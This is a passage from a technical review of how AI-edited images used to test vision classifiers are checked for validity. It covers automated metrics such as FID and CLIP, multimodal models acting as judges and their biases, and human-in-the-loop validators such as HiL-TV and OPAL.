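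The style and snow edits allow a second test, which Wang and colleagues don't make. They say neither score clearly distinguishes the methods here, but the Inception Score again matches the human ranking exactly, this time for five methods, which has a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. FID's correlation with the human ranking is lower than before, at −0.6. Precision, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence that the traditional method best preserves validity, has a correlation of 0.3 here and −0.6 for the text-only edits.

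Two perfect matches are unlikely to be luck, even though four of the methods are the same in both. But the matches may have little to do with validity. InstructPix2Pix returned many of the snow seeds nearly unchanged, and so did the traditional method outside driving scenes. An unchanged photograph looks valid to people, and a classifier trained on such photographs usually recognises its subject with confidence, which raises the Inception Score. The two methods with the best Inception Scores for style and snow have the lowest average alignment, at 1.1 and 2.0, compared with 2.8 to 3.3 for the others. Some methods could therefore have received better ratings and Inception Scores because they edited the images less.

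Something similar may have happened with the text-only edits. Many of their seeds are photographs of different dog breeds, and Inception-v3 has classes for 120 breeds. Its score rises when an editor leaves the dog clear enough for the classifier to identify a breed. That is useful for testing a breed classifier, but the score doesn't measure whether that breed matches the one in the seed.

Wang and colleagues also compare the two groups of edits. They conclude that the editors are better at text-only edits, because these have lower FID and higher precision. But people rated the style and snow edits as slightly more valid, with an average score over the four editors of 3.8, compared with 3.6 for the text-only edits. The two groups' FIDs are also not comparable, because the groups used different seeds and only one included street scenes.

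Small samples add to the uncertainty. The study describes its metric evaluation as larger than the human one but doesn't say how many images it used. Its reported failure rates look like fractions of about 250 images per edit, which would make about 1,000 images per editor for the text-only FID. If the researchers used only the rated images, there were 200. Stein and colleagues, by comparison, used 50,000. Small samples bias FID upward, which would raise all four scores, and random error could easily matter because three of them lie within 1.6 points of each other.

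### CLIP and the dog's missing clothes

Text-only edits have no correct image to compare with, so Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence for each intended result, such as "A dog wearing clothes", and measured its CLIP similarity to the mutated image.

| Edit | CLIP: LLaVA, CogVLM and GPT-4V (each) | CLIP: InstructPix2Pix | People: LLaVA, CogVLM, GPT-4V | People: InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
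| Library background | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.3, 1.1, 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Clothes | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.9, 1.4, 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Bionic legs | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.8, 1.3, 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Glasses | 0.50 | 0.52 | 3.8, 2.4, 3.2 | 4.2 |

The three description-based editors get the same CLIP score to two decimals on every edit, although people preferred GPT-4V to CogVLM each time. InstructPix2Pix always scores 0.01 or 0.02 higher than those three. People also rated it highest on the background and glasses edits, but lowest on clothes and legs, where it often left the dog unchanged.

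The editor's small lead may come from its training. Brooks and colleagues had filtered the training pairs with CLIP, so the editor learned from changes that CLIP can detect. This explanation is an inference, and the difference of 0.01 may not be meaningful. One could test the explanation by scoring the same images with an embedding network that was not used to make the editor.

The level of the CLIP score is no more informative than the differences. All values exceed 0.4, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the editors added the new content. But "A dog wearing clothes" also fits an undressed dog fairly well, because most of what it describes is a dog. The study doesn't report the right baseline, which is the unedited seeds' similarity to the same sentences. Across the four editors, people's average alignment rating was 1.6 for both the background and the leg edits, yet the average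 CLIP score was almost 0.7 for the background and just over 0.4 for the legs. Different raters judged the two edits, but such a large gap more likely reflects the wording of the sentences than the quality of the edits.

CLIP also has trouble with relations between objects. One photograph included a person, and GPT-4V's version put the bionic legs on the person instead of the dog. The picture still contains a dog and bionic legs, so its embedding can be close to that of "A dog with bionic legs". People noticed the mistake and gave the image a lower score.

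To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues used a program to cut the main subject out of an image. For the library background, they used CLIP to compare the dog in the seed with the dog in the mutated image. For clothes, legs and glasses, they compared only the two backgrounds, because these edits may change the dog's outline. Every editor scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on this metric for every edit, while human ratings ranged from 2.5 to 4.5.

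The metric could not detect the most serious damage, a change to the dog's breed, which is what the system under test has to name. The program removes the dog from both images before comparing them, so if an editor turns a beagle into a poodle while adding glasses, the matching lawns still score close to 1. The high scores support the claim that the editors mostly left the backgrounds alone, but they don't show that the editors preserved everything they should have.

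For the library background, the comparison does include the dog, and the CLIP scores are just as high, at 0.95 or 0.96, while people gave about 3. CLIP may be too coarse to detect changes to a dog that is still clearly a dog. The raters may also have given lower ratings because of changes elsewhere in the picture.

### Failures from images that did not show the mutation

Wang and colleagues also ran the mutated images through three ImageNet classifiers and counted failures. They first applied DeepHunter's rule, which limits how much the pixels may change, using settings they had observed to remove most invalid images. A new background changes much of the picture, so the settings must have been loose enough to allow that.

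The highest failure rates in the study, 14% to 16%, came from general photographs to which the traditional method was supposed to add snow. People had rated these images 0.1 for alignment and 4.5 for both other properties, so the images looked like the seeds and showed no snow. The classifiers had failed on changes that people could barely see, and Wang and colleagues warn that such results give a false impression that classifiers are sensitive to weather. The failures may still be real errors, but a developer who responded by collecting snowy training photographs would not be addressing their cause.

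The opposite happened when the editors added clothes to dogs. InstructPix2Pix caused failures on only 1% to 3% of its images, against 7% to 11% for the other editors. Its alignment score was 0.7, so most of its dogs were probably not wearing clothes. Without the ratings, a tester might conclude that the classifiers cope well with dressed dogs.

The results for the library background are harder to interpret. InstructPix2Pix caused failures on 11% to 13% of the images, about twice as many as the other editors on average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on the background to recognise the subject. InstructPix2Pix was the only editor that changed the background with some success, which supports their explanation. But people rated the validity of these images at only 2.6, so some failures may have occurred because the editor damaged the dogs' appearance. Separating the two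 causes would require ratings of the individual images that failed, but the published ratings are averages.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The metrics are judged against the human scores, which have weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between the two raters of each mutation, so an average of 3 could mean that both thought an image mediocre or that one gave it 5 and the other 1. The same two people rated all the versions of a seed, which makes comparisons between editors much more reliable than comparisons between mutations. If glasses and bionic legs received different scores, the reason may be that different pairs of students rated them.

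The instructions may have led the students to exaggerate small differences between images. The researchers chose scores from 1 to 5 for images that met a requirement because a mutation had up to five implementations, and they told the students that their scores should be distinguishable. A student who took this literally might have given five equally good images five different scores. This would have been difficult because the students saw the mutated images one at a time in shuffled order, and many of the average scores are nearly equal.

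Averages also don't show how many images a tester could use. Wang and colleagues treat any average above 2 as satisfactory, which includes InstructPix2Pix's 2.6 for alignment on the library background. An average of 2.6 could come from 100 scores of which 52 were 5 and 48 were 0, so nearly half would be complete failures. InstructPix2Pix also averaged 2.6 for validity on this edit, but the two averages don't show whether the images with a proper library were also the ones that looked valid. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem in *TECCI* by counting an edit as successful only if it passed on every property.

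Raters did not have to name the breed or the object for any of the three questions, so the study has no direct measure of label preservation. An expert might find that some high-scoring edits had changed the label. The students' knowledge of software testing helped them judge whether an edit was suitable for a test, but it did not qualify them to tell 120 breeds apart.

### Later editors

The editors in this study date from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 journal version, Wang and colleagues still conclude that such editors complement traditional mutations but can't replace them. They also present new metrics for these edits and offer the framework and images as a benchmark, which would let others repeat the comparison with newer editors.

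Human results were more favourable for *DILLEMA*, a 2025 test generator that combines a language model with a diffusion model constrained by additional control inputs. Baresi, Hu and colleagues report that 2,500 participants, far more than the 20 students, confirmed with high agreement that the images were valid and realistic. This suggests that a carefully controlled combination of the two kinds of model can do better. However, the study doesn't replicate the earlier one because it tests a different tool, and an image can be valid and realistic without showing the intended change.

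Testers may need to expect a different main defect from newer editors. In the 2024 ratings of text-only edits, alignment was the weakest property, averaging 2.0 across the four editors, compared with 3.3 for faithfulness and 3.6 for validity. The five leading editors in *TECCI* did best at following the instruction and markedly worse at leaving the rest of the image alone. The two studies used different instructions and scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable. If the pattern holds for ordinary test mutations, though, fewer failures will be hidden by unedited images, and more images will contain unrequested changes alongside the requested one, which cause false failures and wrong diagnoses. A faithfulness metric that ignores the main subject would then be a bigger problem than it was in 2024.

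## Multimodal models as raters

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, CLIP gave nearly the same score to every editor's attempt to dress a dog. A tester can instead ask a multimodal model, which reads images and text and answers in text, whether the dog is wearing clothes. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. A judge needs no correct image for comparison, and it can give a separate answer for each property of the edit. Several studies have measured how well judges agree with people on generated and edited images, but much less is known about how well they agree on images that made a vision model fail.

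### From a scale to a list of questions

In the simplest procedure, which copies a human rating study, a program sends the multimodal model the seed, the mutated image, the editing instruction and a scale. In the prompt from *VINS-120K* (2026), a data set for high-resolution image editing, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and measures how faithfully the second image follows the instruction. The prompt also includes a warning that the two images may be identical, in which case the edit has failed. The warning is useful because an unchanged seed has no visible flaw to lower its score.

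Unlike a score of 6, a list of questions shows whether the glasses are faint or the beagle has become a poodle. The following list, written for this example, checks the result of the instruction "put glasses on the dog".

| Property | Image provided | Question | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Seed | Is the dog wearing glasses? | No |
| Alignment | Mutated | Is the dog wearing glasses? | Yes |
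| Label preservation | Mutated | Which of these breeds is the dog, or can't you tell? | The seed's breed |
| Faithfulness | Both | Where the glasses don't cover them, are the dog's coat, ears and muzzle the same? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Both | Is the dog in the same pose? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Both | Apart from the glasses, has anything appeared, disappeared or moved? | No |
| Naturalness | Mutated | Are there smears, broken outlines or misplaced body parts? | Yes means reject |

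The control exposes a judge that answers "yes" to everything. The breed question omits both the seed and the expected breed, since either could suggest the answer, as it can to a human rater. The second question catches editors that return the input unchanged, and the faithfulness questions catch those that generate an entirely new image. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) found that both defects are common.

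A judge with a longer list of questions rejects more good images. If it answers each of the seven questions correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a flawless image passes all seven only about 70% of the time. A tester might therefore reject an image for a wrong breed but only flag it for a changed pose.

The judge can also output a confidence level with its answer. In *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), other programs first find the relevant objects in an image or clip and outline them in colour. The judge then receives it with a candidate description, classifies the two as consistent or inconsistent, and outputs its confidence. A tester could have people check the low-confidence answers, but would first need to establish that those answers are wrong more often.

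Some pipelines generate a new image whenever the judge rejects one. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether each generated picture showed the intended object and whether the generator had added text to it. Of 78,872 pictures, 16,992 (22%) failed the first check and 12,207 (15%) failed the second. The program made up to three attempts per picture. Retrying saves test cases, but it also gives bad images more chances to pass. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad images and the generator can't make a good one, a bad image gets through within three attempts 27% of the time.

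### Agreement on generated and edited images

A model's accuracy as a rater can depend heavily on how the tester asks the question. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) wrote 801 difficult prompts for image generators, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131. A judge often gets the total wrong if asked for it directly, so their program has Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, draw a box around each die and check the boxes, repeating this until they pass or the attempts run out. Ordinary code then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. The researchers call this *grounding* the answer in evidence.

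Forty-one people answered 365 questions about the images, with three people per question, and the majority answer counted as correct. On the 117 questions that needed grounding, the judge's direct answers matched people's on 80 (68.4%), and its grounded answers matched on 107 (91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 95%). Over all 365 questions, agreement was 95.3%.

These percentages do not correct for chance agreement. The method also gives no result when grounding fails, for example because an object is too small, partly hidden or close in colour to the background. A tester might therefore get no result for a distant pedestrian in fog. The method also needs many calls to the judge, an average of 59.5 per image.

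Grounding could still be useful for mutated images. For the dog with glasses, the judge could draw separate boxes around the dog's head and the glasses, and a program could check that the boxes overlap. The same check for bionic legs might have caught GPT-4V's version, in which the legs were on a person.

*Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with expert annotators on 2,400 generated or edited images. It studied whether image generators place the first thing a prompt mentions on the left, even when it belongs on the right. On a clock face, for example, the 9 belongs on the left, even if the prompt mentions the 3 first. The table gives Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance, over all 2,400 images. Its other columns show the share of generated images with the correct layout, according to each judge and to people, excluding images without a clear layout.

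| Judge | Kappa | Correct: prompt in left-to-right order | Correct: prompt in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 | 85.3% | 12.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 | 84.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.62 | 97.0% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B | 0.47 | 91.4% | 23.8% |
| People | – | 82.0% | 9.2% |

The four models on this list are similar in size, but as judges they range from quite reliable to barely usable. When the prompt matched the layout, the percentage of images that InternVL3 rated correct was within three points of the human percentage. When the prompt was reversed, most images were wrong, and InternVL3 rated more than two and a half times as many images correct as people did. So a judge's total can be nearly correct on easy images but badly wrong on images where the generator usually fails.

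How well a model's ratings agree with people's also depends on the property being rated. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark of edits that require some reasoning, scores instruction following, consistency with the original and visual plausibility separately. Four people rated 200 edited images, and the researchers chose the judge that best matched them on each property. The rank correlation with people's scores was 0.84 for instruction following but only 0.41 for plausibility. Yet the mean error was lower for plausibility, at 0.27, than for instruction following, at 0.48. This can happen if nearly all the images look plausible, because a judge that gives them all a high score is rarely far off but can't pick out the bad ones, which is what a tester needs it to do.

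Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues had three people rate each image for relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, coherence and artefacts, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same criteria. Automated judges ranked images much as people did, with an accuracy of up to 0.79, close to people's agreement with each other. They were worse at identifying the specific object or region that was wrong, which is a serious limitation if the tester wants to know whether a classifier failed because of the glasses or because of an accidental change to the dog's ears.

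### Judges in tests of vision models

Testers of vision models already use multimodal models as judges, mostly for tasks other than deciding whether a failure is fair. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from written requirements, for example that a classifier must label an animal with feathers, wings and a beak as a kind of bird. To find training images for the generator, the researchers ask a multimodal model yes/no questions about individual features. They found it "quite accurate" relative to human annotations, but on a collection of ordinary portraits rather than mutated images.

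*SeFaR*, a later framework (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge to diagnose failures. An editor changes one feature of a scene, such as the vehicle ahead. If the system under test then breaks a requirement, the judge compares the seed image with the mutated one and lists what changed. A program groups descriptions that mean the same, such as "blue" and "dark blue". In one case, the analysis linked failures to the colour teal, which the testers had not listed. But if the judge reports the new colour and misses that the vehicle is now closer, the diagnosis is wrong.

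*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), which tests robots' control software, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge to filter edited images before the test. An editor makes four versions of a camera image, and Gemini picks the best one or rejects them all. *VLTest* uses its judge after the test to confirm or dismiss possible failures, but the share of possible failures it confirms does not measure how often people would agree with it.

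In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison between a multimodal model and people on images that fool classifiers. They studied six attacks that recolour or redraw photographs. The 346 participants noticed the modifications made by all six, while GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from only four. Both were judging whether an image looked modified, which matters to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. A tester who adds snow wants the change to be visible and needs to know whether the label still holds. For that question, the best-measured agreement between models and people still comes from image generation and editing.

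### Ratings that move for the wrong reason

A judge may miss a small edit because most of the image is unchanged. *DiffSeg30k* (2025), a collection of edited images, used Qwen2.5-VL to score each edit and discarded about half. The paper reports that the model sometimes scored the whole image instead of the edited region, and it accepts the loss of some good edits in favor of a strict filter. In testing, the same error can also let bad edits through, such as a botched pair of glasses in an otherwise good photograph.

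Newer judges can be at least as good as people at finding flaws, though. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered more than 80% of yes/no questions about AI-generated images, compared with 73% for the best human rater. GPT-5.2 answered 70% correctly, so the choice of judge matters here too.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, giving the judge the editor's full instruction could make it too critical, and it rejected many acceptable edits, so the researchers used a shorter version that named only the main change, such as the new colour of a mat. This probably helps because a usable image may still miss some of the many details in a long instruction. However, the judge no longer checks those details, so any that matter need their own questions.

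*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) measured such effects systematically. Five MLLM judges rated 1,196 edits from 1 to 10 for instruction adherence, editing quality and preservation of detail. The researchers then added cues that should not affect the ratings, such as a brighter image or a claim that most other raters liked the edit. They used other models and human annotators to check that the visual cues left the requested edit intact. They also measured how much each judge's ratings varied without any cue.

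The invented majority opinion raised all three ratings from every judge. A sticker covering at most 4% of the image moved the ratings more than any change to the whole image. It shifted GPT-5.5's rating for preservation of detail by almost two points on average, which is defensible if the rating fell, because an unrequested sticker is a faithfulness defect. The change in ratings for following the instruction is harder to defend. For Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, these ratings moved by more than a point, about four times as much as without a cue.

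Some judges also give different ratings when asked the same question again. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings differed by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points between repeats, while Kimi's differed by about 0.2. A tester who accepts images with a score of at least 7 could therefore get a different test set from each run with Gemini. Averaging several answers would reduce this noise, but not a bias that affects all of them.

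The order in which a model sees two edits can change which one it prefers. Swapping the images reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's decisions, while repeating the question unchanged reversed 10.5%. A common remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only the consistent answers, which would leave about 39% of Qwen3.5's comparisons. Testers who need to accept or reject individual images can avoid the problem by having the model judge each one separately.

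In this audit, drawing a box around the edited region to help the judge find a small edit also shifted its ratings. In *GenOlympiad*, boxes improved the answers. The findings may differ because the judge in *GenOlympiad* only confirmed what each box contained, and code worked out the result. A judge that scores an image with a box drawn on it may treat the box as part of the picture.

Huang and colleagues also show how to calibrate a judge. For the models that checked their cues, they measured false alarms on images without a cue, and sensitivity by blurring the edited region or partly reverting it to the original. A tester can do the same with copies of the seed, good edits and deliberately damaged edits. A tester who did this before the main run and then left the prompt unchanged would at least learn how often the judge misses damage of a known size.

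### Related models and shared errors

A judge may favour images from a related model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that text-only judges prefer their own output, but there is less evidence for image edits. In their audit, telling GPT-5.5 or Gemini which model had supposedly made an edit changed the ratings hardly more than a control without any cue. This does not rule out that a judge prefers a related model's style without knowing which model made the edit.

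*SeFaR* pairs an editor and a judge from the same model family, Qwen-Image-Edit and Qwen2.5-VL. One of its case studies adds dust storms to Mars rover photographs. If both models had learned the same incorrect appearance for a Martian dust storm, the judge would describe an unrealistic image as a dust storm. The study did not measure whether this happens.

Choosing a judge from another developer helps only if the two models make different mistakes. On *GenOlympiad*'s 365 questions, Gemini disagreed with the human majority on 17. GPT-5.6 disagreed with Gemini on only about 12, so it must have given the same answer as Gemini on at least five of the 17 (calculated from the published percentages). The same holds for GPT-4.1. The human majority may have been wrong in some of these cases. Still, the high agreement among the three judges, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness, is only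 weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

A judge's errors are most harmful when the system under test makes the same ones. Suppose 1,000 mutated images are all valid and have kept their labels. The system misreads 50 of them, and the judge also misreads 50. If their errors are independent, the judge will discard only two or three of the system's 50 real failures as unfair tests. If half of their errors coincide, it will discard 25. The judge's accuracy over all 1,000 images is 95% in both cases.

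The risk is greatest when the system under test is itself a multimodal model. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) used human raters to check tests of such models. Participants saw the same altered image and prompt as the model, and either drew boxes around the requested objects or rejected the task, for instance because the image was unclear. The study collected 2,976 assessments for about €124, or roughly four cents each, so a tester has little reason to rely on a model judge alone for a sample of this size.

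### Images selected by a failure

Even if the judge and the system under test make unrelated errors, agreement on ordinary mutated images is weak evidence of agreement on failures. In Baresi and colleagues' study of *DILLEMA*, people found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images (99.7%) still matched their label. In a separate sample of 100 images that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified, they considered only 82.7% valid. Images that no longer match their label are more likely to cause a reported failure, so a sample of failures contains a larger share of them.

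A judge that accepted every image would agree with people on 99.7% of the random images, even though it could not detect invalid ones. On the failures, its agreement would fall to 82.7%. Agreement would also fall, but by less, for a judge that accepted 99% of valid images and rejected 60% of invalid ones. It would agree with people on 98.9% of the random images and 92% of the failures, and about 8% of the failures it accepted would be invalid. The random sample contains only one invalid image, which is far too few to estimate how often a judge rejects invalid images.

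This calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising valid images in both groups. It may well be worse on the failures, which are more likely to include unusual lighting, hidden objects and ambiguous shapes. InternVL3's results in *Order Is Not Layout* show how much a judge's error can depend on the kind of image, although the images in that paper were not chosen because a classifier had failed on them.

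Human answers also become less reliable on difficult images. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined 2,972 challenging ImageNet images. They saw GPT-4o's answer, the two existing human-made labels and another model's prediction, in random order and without knowing the sources. GPT-4o's answers matched the earlier corrected labels on about 34% of the images and the new labels on about 55%. In roughly half of the cases, the annotators either confirmed GPT-4o's answer as the only correct one or added it to the existing label. Some may have accepted a plausible answer because it was on the list, but when a judge model disagrees with a human label on such images, the model is not always wrong.

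To find out whether a judge is good enough, a tester therefore has to compare its answers with people's on images that the system under test got wrong, including some that the judge rejected. Several people should label each image without seeing the judge's answer. If they can't agree on what a mutated image shows, a confident answer from the judge doesn't make that image a fair test.

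## Training a validity classifier on human labels

Human labels on a sample of mutated images can be used to train an automated validator as well as to check a judge. In HiL-TV, a human-in-the-loop validator by Ghobari and colleagues, a person labels some pairs of seed and mutated images as valid or invalid. A small classifier learns to predict these labels from thirteen metrics, and the person then labels only pairs for which its predictions are uncertain.

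### From thirteen scores to a decision

Nine of the metrics work on pixels, including MSE, PSNR and SSIM. VIF estimates how much of the seed's visual information survives. A texture index compares patterns of grey levels, and the Wasserstein score measures how much pixel value has to move to turn one image into the other. The last three (Kullback–Leibler divergence, histogram intersection and histogram correlation) compare how often each pixel value occurs, so shuffling an image's pixels would not change their scores.

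The other four metrics rely on trained networks. They are the cosine similarity of features, a feature-map difference, a comparison of segmentation masks, and an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

A power-grid photograph of 512 by 320 pixels has almost half a million colour values. A classifier that receives thirteen scores instead can learn from a few hundred labels and retrain almost instantly. Ghobari and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier and got the best results overall from a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that are each trained on a different random sample of the labelled pairs. The forest outputs the answer with the most votes from its trees, and that answer's share of the votes can serve as a measure of confidence.

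HiL-TV then works as follows:

1. A person labels a starting set, and the classifier trains on it.
2. The classifier predicts the validity of every other pair. HiL-TV accepts each prediction with a confidence of at least α and moves the pair to the finished set.
3. A person labels up to β pairs, drawn at random from those that remain, and these also join the finished set.
4. The classifier retrains on the whole finished set, and the process returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

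This is a form of *active learning*, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label.

Suppose the starting set has 649 pairs, α is 95% and β is 58. These settings match one of the published runs, but the votes are invented. One pair shows a utility pole before and after an editor added snow. In the first round, 71 of 100 trees vote "valid", so the pair stays in the pool. The random batch leaves it out but includes other snowy poles with similar scores, and the person accepts most of them. After retraining, 88 trees vote "valid". A few rounds later 96 do, so HiL-TV records the pair as valid without anyone having looked at it.

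That decision is final, and the pair becomes training data for later rounds. If the image is invalid, the classifier learns from a wrong label and may accept similar images with more confidence. A higher α makes such mistakes rarer but leaves more pairs for the person to label.

### Two meanings of "valid"

The industrial data are SmartInside AI's 7,623 power-grid photographs with simulated weather. Two labellers trained for about three hours and then compared each edited image with its seed. They rejected images with missing equipment, strong distortion, unnatural light or invented objects. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69. The researchers dropped the images on which the labellers disagreed. They report this as about 13% of the images, but the totals work out to nearly 15%.

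The company's experts then reviewed every image that the labellers had passed and rejected those in which a defect had appeared or disappeared. They did not review the images that the labellers had rejected, so any valid images rejected by mistake stayed rejected. The final set has 6,493 pairs, 54.2% of them valid.

The public data set has 1,574 pairs from the CIFAR-10 part of Hu and colleagues' 200-millisecond experiment. A pair is valid if most participants gave the mutated image the same label as the original, "car" or "not car", and 80.7% of pairs were valid. Under this rule, unreadable images can count as valid. If frost completely hides a cat, people will probably answer "not car", which matches the original's label. This may have happened often, because half of the original images showed something other than a car.

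### Accuracy and effort

Ghobari and colleagues ran HiL-TV with 720 combinations of settings on each data set. The company was interested in accuracies of 96% and 99%, and the table shows the runs that reached them with the least manual labelling. The published accuracy covers the whole data set, including the pairs labelled by hand, which count as correct. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, show the errors among the automatic labels. The support vector machine in the first row is a classifier that separates valid from invalid pairs with a boundary.

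| Data | Accuracy | Classifier | Labelled by hand | Automatic labels | Errors | Error rate, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | Support vector machine | 19.5% | 5,227 | 260 | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 99% | Random forest | 43.0% | 3,701 | 65 | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | Random forest | 48.8% | 806 | 63 | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | Random forest | 82.1% | 282 | 16 | 5.6% |

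To reach 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a tester has to label more than 80% of the images, and more than 5% of the automatic labels are still wrong. The classifier still saves work compared with labelling random pairs and accepting the rest, which would require labelling about 79% of the CIFAR-10 images to reach 96% accuracy and about 95% to reach 99%. On the power-grid data, the same targets would require labelling 91% and 98%.

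The company was willing to label at most 40% of the images for 96% accuracy and 60% for 99%. HiL-TV met both limits on the power-grid data and neither on CIFAR-10. The choice of classifier mattered most, followed by α, while the batch size and the size of the starting set made little difference. A single decision tree never exceeded 93.2% accuracy on the power-grid data, possibly because its confidence is often near 100% even when it is wrong, so HiL-TV accepts its predictions too early.

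These results are optimistic because the researchers picked the best runs after the fact, using labels for every image, which a tester wouldn't have. They also simulated the human labeller by looking up the final label, so the labeller never made a mistake. If a real labeller got 5% of the pairs wrong, the 99% run would fall to about 97%. The data also left out the pairs that the trained labellers had disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

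*AI for the Routine, Humans for the Complex* (Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati, 2025) presents OPAL, a method for choosing α. The tester specifies a target accuracy, and an optimiser finds the confidence threshold that needs the least manual work while meeting the target on a small labelled subset. For example, with 200 pairs in that subset and a target of 99%, the optimiser would choose the lowest threshold at which at most two pairs get a wrong automatic label.

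The threshold may not work as well on the remaining images, because two errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6%. Amini and colleagues used OPAL to label seven image collections with a target of 100%. With its recommended settings, OPAL reached 98.8% on average, and people labelled 44.4% of the images by hand.

For validation, OPAL used the same thirteen metrics and was compared with four baselines, including HiL-TV with and without active learning. On average, OPAL needed 28.8% less manual work and was 4.5% more accurate than the baselines. These averages include two weak single-metric baselines, so they don't show how much OPAL improves on the full HiL-TV.

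### The gain over a single metric

Ghobari and colleagues also compared HiL-TV with two simpler validators, one using only VIF and the other only reconstruction error. Each accepted or rejected pairs using a single threshold, chosen to maximize accuracy on hand-labelled pairs. The researchers gave all methods labels for 25%, 50% or 75% of the data and repeated each comparison 20 times.

HiL-TV's average accuracy was 97.0%. On average, 96.7% of the pairs it accepted were valid, and it accepted 99.5% of the valid pairs. Even without active learning, the thirteen metrics together were 4.6 points more accurate than VIF and 15.0 points more accurate than reconstruction error. Active learning added another 7.5 points. (The paper's headline figure, an improvement of at least 12.9%, adds these 7.5 points to a gain of 5.4, which the detailed results report for precision. The gains in accuracy add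 up to 12.1.)

The single-metric validators were tested under unfavorable conditions. The VIF validator had to use one threshold for rain, fog and snow, although Hu and colleagues had found that the tolerable loss of VIF depends on the transformation. The researchers also suspect that reconstruction error did badly on the power-grid images mainly because they had not adapted the autoencoder's architecture to those images.

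The gain from active learning is harder to interpret. Part of it comes from giving the difficult pairs to the person, which leaves the classifier with easier ones. That helps the tester but doesn't mean that the classifier has improved. The paper excludes training data from the test sets but doesn't specify whether this includes pairs that the person labelled during the loop. If those pairs counted as correct answers, they alone could add almost four points, about half of the gain, in a loop that uses its full labelling budget.

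### Which metrics agree with the labels

Ghobari and colleagues correlated each metric with the validity labels, coding valid pairs as 1 and invalid pairs as 0. Similarity metrics should correlate positively with the labels, and difference metrics negatively.

| Metric | Power grid | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of features | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| VIF | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Feature-map difference | −0.58 | −0.28 |
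| SSIM | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| PSNR | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Texture index | −0.42 | −0.03 |
| Segmentation score | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Wasserstein score | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| MSE | −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Histogram intersection | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Histogram correlation | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.02 | −0.09 |

Cosine similarity, the best metric for the power-grid images, is useless on CIFAR-10. The strongest metric there, the feature-map difference, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the labels. The researchers attribute the weaker correlations to the low resolution of the CIFAR-10 images. The labelling rule may also contribute, since no similarity metric can predict that an unreadable image of a cat counts as valid while an equally unreadable image of a car doesn't.

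The relationship between histogram correlation and validity even changes sign on CIFAR-10, where images with a histogram closer to the seed's were slightly less likely to be valid. This could be because JPEG compression can ruin a tiny photograph without changing its histogram much, while brightening shifts the whole histogram but often leaves the object recognisable.

The researchers then checked the five strongest metrics on each data set for redundancy. Only one pair, cosine similarity and VIF on the power-grid images, had a correlation above 0.9. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the value as 0.93.

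The paper concludes that the metrics mostly contribute unique information, but the power-grid figures suggest more overlap than that. If two metrics have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the labels and ρ with each other, the best weighted sum of the two accounts for this share of the variation in the labels:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ρ) / (1 − ρ²)

Cosine similarity alone accounts for 0.78², or 60.8%, of the variance in human ratings. Adding VIF raises this to 61.3%. The correlations in Ghobari's thesis imply that adding PSNR, SSIM or the feature-map difference instead would also gain less than one percentage point. Some of HiL-TV's advantage over VIF may therefore come from including one better metric, cosine similarity. The paper doesn't compare HiL-TV with a validator based on cosine similarity alone, which would have tested this.

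Metrics can also be combined by training a classifier on them instead of taking a weighted sum. In her thesis, Ghobari trained all four kinds of classifier on every subset of four metrics from the power-grid data. The most accurate classifier of each kind used three or four of the metrics. The best, a support vector machine with PSNR, cosine similarity and the feature-map difference, reached 90.3% accuracy without active learning.

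### How weak metrics help one another

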